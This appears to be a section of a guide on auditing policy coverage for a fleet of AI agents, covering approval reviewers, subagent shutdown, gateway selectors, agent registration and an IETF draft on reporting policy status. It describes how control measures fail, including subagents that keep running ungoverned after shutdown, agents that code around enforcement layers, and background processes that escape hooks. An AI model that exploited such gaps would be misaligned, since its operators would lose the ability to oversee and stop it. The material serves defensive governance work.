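Planted test calls can confirm each "yes" in the table of 12 pairs. Where a policy sends requests to a person for approval, the auditor has to test the reviewer too. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known-bad requests to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They would run this test at the normal workload, because a reviewer who spots a fraudulent refund in a quiet hour may approve it on a busy afternoon. They also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how often reviewers overrule the agent. If reviewers approve every refund within two seconds, the approval step probably stops very few bad requests.

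The auditor should also stop an agent and check what happens to its subagents. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an organisation shuts down the main agent while its subagents continue "running invisibly and ungoverned". They propose that the main agent pass the shutdown signal to every agent it has started, and that each subagent have a time limit in case the signal fails. In the example fleet, the auditor would stop Coder during a task and check a minute later whether the helper's process is still running.

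### Sorting the gaps

A list of nine gaps is easier to act on when the auditor groups them by the work they need. Microsoft's *Decide where policies need agent-specific configuration*, a training page for its compliance software Purview, offers one way to do this. As of December 2026, it tells administrators to ask three questions about each agent and each kind of protection:

- Does this protection exist for this type of agent?
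- Does a policy explicitly include this agent?
- Does the agent behave in some way that stops the policy from working as intended?

Most combinations are then already covered, need to be added to the policy, or need a change to the policy's design. In other cases, the protection may not exist for that agent.

Three pairs in the example fleet are already covered. Another three, Research's two tools and `ops-deploy.run`, need to be added to the policy. The two refund pairs are in scope but need a change before the policy works as intended. The gateway can't protect the last four, which are the shell and file calls.

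Microsoft warns that policies aimed only at human users miss agents, even when an agent does something that would raise an alert if a person did it. Adding the agent to the policy may not be enough. When an agent on Microsoft's Agent 365 platform summarises a document labelled "Highly Confidential", the summary has no label, so a policy that selects documents by that label would miss it. When a data-loss policy blocks one of Microsoft's agents, the agent also receives no notice and continues its task. Its owner has to read the alerts to find out that something has broken.

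Some gaps can't be fixed, such as Microsoft Security Copilot's lack of support for data-loss policies. For these, Microsoft advises documenting the gap, checking whether monitoring would detect the harm, and asking an authorized person to accept the remaining risk. An accepted gap should still count as uncovered. If the auditor removed it from the denominator, measured coverage would rise each time a risk was accepted, even though the agents could still do the same things.

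### Repairing the fleet

| Repair | Pairs gained | Pairs covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3 | 25% |
| Change Research's label to `env=prod` | 2 | 5 | 42% |
| Add the pattern `ops-deploy.*` | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| Set the refund rule to enforce | 2 | 8 | 67% |
| Label the helper and enforce the policy on Coder's machine | 4 | 12 | 100% |

The table isn't ordered by risk. Correcting Research's label and enforcing the refund rule each add two pairs, but an unlimited refund can cost the company far more than an unchecked web search. The refund rule should come first, once the operator has checked the rule's trial log for legitimate refunds it would have blocked.

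The last repair has two parts that depend on each other. Labelling the helper alone adds no coverage, because its calls still run where no enforcement point exists. Enforcing the policy on Coder's machine without the label adds only Coder's own two pairs. An operator who labels the helper first and sees no improvement in coverage might wrongly conclude that the label is useless and remove it.

Even the final 100% depends on how finely the auditor divides the paths. The table treats `shell.run` as one path, but a shell command can also leave a background process running or schedule a job for later. Counting these separately for Coder and its helper would raise the total from 12 pairs to 16. If the operator enforces the policy with a hook in the harness, the hook would check the commands themselves but miss the four new pairs, so coverage would fall to 75%. A sandbox or kernel control could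 cover some of the missed pairs.

### Repeating the audit

US federal civilian agencies must run automated discovery of their hardware every seven days, according to GAO. That interval suits computers, which usually stay in place for years, but a weekly scan can miss a helper agent that exists for less than a minute. The harness should therefore record every agent it starts, and the auditor should work from those records.

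Many of the faults in earlier examples followed a change that nobody thought of as a change to safety policy, such as moving a tool server into a plugin, upgrading a gateway or adding a second agent to a chain. The audit script should run after these changes as well as after policy edits. Comparing each run with the previous one then shows people which pairs have changed.

Limits on subagents reduce what can go wrong between audits. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum lifespan for each agent, along with caps on how many subagents can run at once and how many requests they can make. These limits don't apply the missing policy, but an overlooked subagent with a one-hour lifespan can't keep working for months.

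### Preventing gaps before an audit

An operator can prevent some of these faults. The table shows four preventive measures applied one at a time to the nine gaps in the original fleet.

| Measure | Effect on the fleet | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unregistered agents | The helper cannot start | 7 |
| Accept only `prod` or `dev` as the `env` label | Research gets the right label; the helper gets a label, but its calls still run locally | 7 |
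| Refuse any call at the gateway that no policy selects | Research's calls and Coder's deployments fail until someone fixes the selectors | 6 |
| Report which policies have taken effect | Depends on what the report includes | up to 9 |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes how registration could work. Each agent has a record of its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. The record also includes a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition, which changes if someone edits the agent's prompt or adds a tool. A policy engine recomputes the hash at the start of every task and rejects any agent that lacks the required information or no longer matches its record.

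This does part of step 8 automatically, because nobody can add a tool to a registered agent without registering the agent again. But every small edit to a prompt also stops the agent until somebody re-registers it. The hash also wouldn't change if somebody edited something outside the agent's definition, such as the gateway's policy.

Registration works only if an agent can't start without the policy engine's approval. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent is supposed to consult the engine but can skip the call. Coder starts its helper on its own machine, so the harness on that machine would have to request approval before starting the helper. Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent able to write code might get around whatever layer intercepts its actions. Their paper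 is conceptual and reports no experiments, and all three authors are affiliated with the company Kyvvu.

Requiring a label is simpler, but limiting its permitted values matters more. A form that required an `env` label but accepted any text would still have let an owner enter `production`. Limiting the choices to `prod` and `dev` would have prevented that, although an owner could still choose the wrong one.

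Default-deny turns the selector mistakes at the gateway into refused calls. It has no effect on the shell and file calls, or on refunds, which the policy selects but only records. Combining it with registration and fixed labels would deal with every fault in a label or a pattern. Gaps would remain for the two refund pairs, for Coder's local calls and, once somebody had registered the helper, for the helper's local calls.

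To find policies that are configured but aren't working, the operator needs reports from the enforcement points. *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model* (Zhao, Pang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a common format for these reports. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft separates the policy an operator has assigned from the policy a gateway has applied. A gateway would have to report each applied policy as pending, active, partially active, stale, failed or withdrawn. "Partially active" means that the policy has reached only some of the required enforcement points, and "stale" means that it relies on out-of-date information about where an agent connects.

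When a policy fails, the gateway must also give a reason, such as a conflict with another policy or an enforcement point it can't reach. The operator should be able to see which policy took precedence in a conflict. This would help with products like agentgateway that drop a field from a newer policy without reporting it. Zhao and colleagues also forbid a gateway from claiming to control one agent through network rules that can't distinguish that agent from others. For example, Coder and its helper share a network address, so a rule based on that address couldn't apply to the helper alone. For access-control policies, the draft recommends that gateways be able to fail closed when information about an agent's connection is missing or stale.

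In the example fleet, a gateway could follow the draft and report the policy as active despite all nine gaps. "Active" means that the policy has reached its intended scope, and an operator who wrote `env=prod` has left Research out of that scope. The draft has no status for record-only mode, so the refund rule could appear to be working. An auditor might catch this by noticing in the draft's counts of permitted and denied requests that the rule had never refused anything. The draft also covers only interactions that a gateway handles, which excludes the shell and file calls.

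The reports would be more useful for detecting a policy that never loaded or an enforcement point that had gone offline. The draft is still a proposal from three employees of the telecoms company China Unicom, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless they update it. For now, an operator who wants this information has to collect it from each product separately and add a field for record-only mode.
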